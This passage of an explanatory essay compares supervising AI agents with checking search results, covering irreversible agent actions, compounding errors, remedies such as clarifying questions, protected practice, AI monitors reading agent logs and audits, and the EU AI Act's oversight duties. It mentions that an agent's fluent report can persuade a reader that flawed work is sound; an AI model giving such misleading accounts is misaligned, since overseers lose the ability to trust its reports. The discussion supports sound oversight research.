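A search engine mostly returned documents, and somebody had to read them before anything happened. An agent can send an email or delete a file by itself. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, some of which may have been tests or simulations.

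A coding agent's mistakes can also compound more than a searcher's. Missing one study doesn't usually make a searcher's next query worse, but an agent that misunderstands the third of 20 requests may carry the mistake into the remaining 17.

An agent also describes its own work, and unlike a list of titles, a fluent report can persuade a reader that the work is sound, as the AI answers did in Microsoft's car-buying experiment. Search researchers could at least try to collect every relevant document and compare the results with that set. A research plan or a business strategy has no such reference set, so the TASTE researchers had to rely on human agreement.

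In some ways, though, agents' work is easier to check than a search. People can run a program and repeat its tests, and software can check every step of a formal proof. The supervisor must still judge whether the tests or the theorem express what people wanted. Users can also question an agent about its work, which Dialog's customers could not do with a set of results.

### Remedies and their costs

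Getting agents to ask more questions takes little effort, and there is good evidence that it helps. Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate in the freelance tasks from 6% to 49%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which improved its results even on a type of task it had not trained on. Questions take up the user's time, so the training penalised irrelevant ones. But questions can't help when neither the agent nor the user recognises that there is a choice to make.

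Protected practice means setting aside time for people to do the work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. A librarian could similarly write an occasional search strategy unaided and compare it with an agent's, which would test both. This takes skilled working time, and none of the colonoscopy studies tested whether it prevents skill loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a less time-consuming approach, in which giving people feedback about their own thinking reduced how much of it they handed over to AI assistants, though this does not yet show that they kept their skills.

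Tests without AI could at least reveal who has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested more reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The contests may have filtered out people who used AI in place of practice, or given ambitious programmers a reason to keep practising. The data can't separate these effects from differences in talent.

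Recording an agent's reasoning and actions takes little effort, but someone has to use the record. Sun and colleagues sorted the evidence in these records into linked groups before giving it to their AI monitors. One model's score for identifying the decision that a user should check rose from 0.38 to 0.48, but the best score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. The specialists who used agents to write proofs took a simpler approach. They had each agent write a status report at a suitable stopping point, then started a new agent and asked it to explain the project's problems and its plan. This often exposed assumptions that had been delaying the work. Bainbridge warned that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

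Independent audits provide the most direct evidence of what a system has missed. They are also the most expensive remedy, because they require a second competent person or a large sample. They are practical for medical reviews, lawsuits and tests of widely used systems, but not for every request to an assistant.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include software that screens job applicants, so these duties will affect some of the recruiters who used to write Boolean search strings.

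The duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products start in August 2028.

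There is therefore no evidence yet on whether Article 14 improves supervision. Neither article sets a test of competence or requires overseers to keep doing the task themselves. An employer might be able to comply by appointing a recruiter who has taken a course on the screening software but has never looked for candidates without it.
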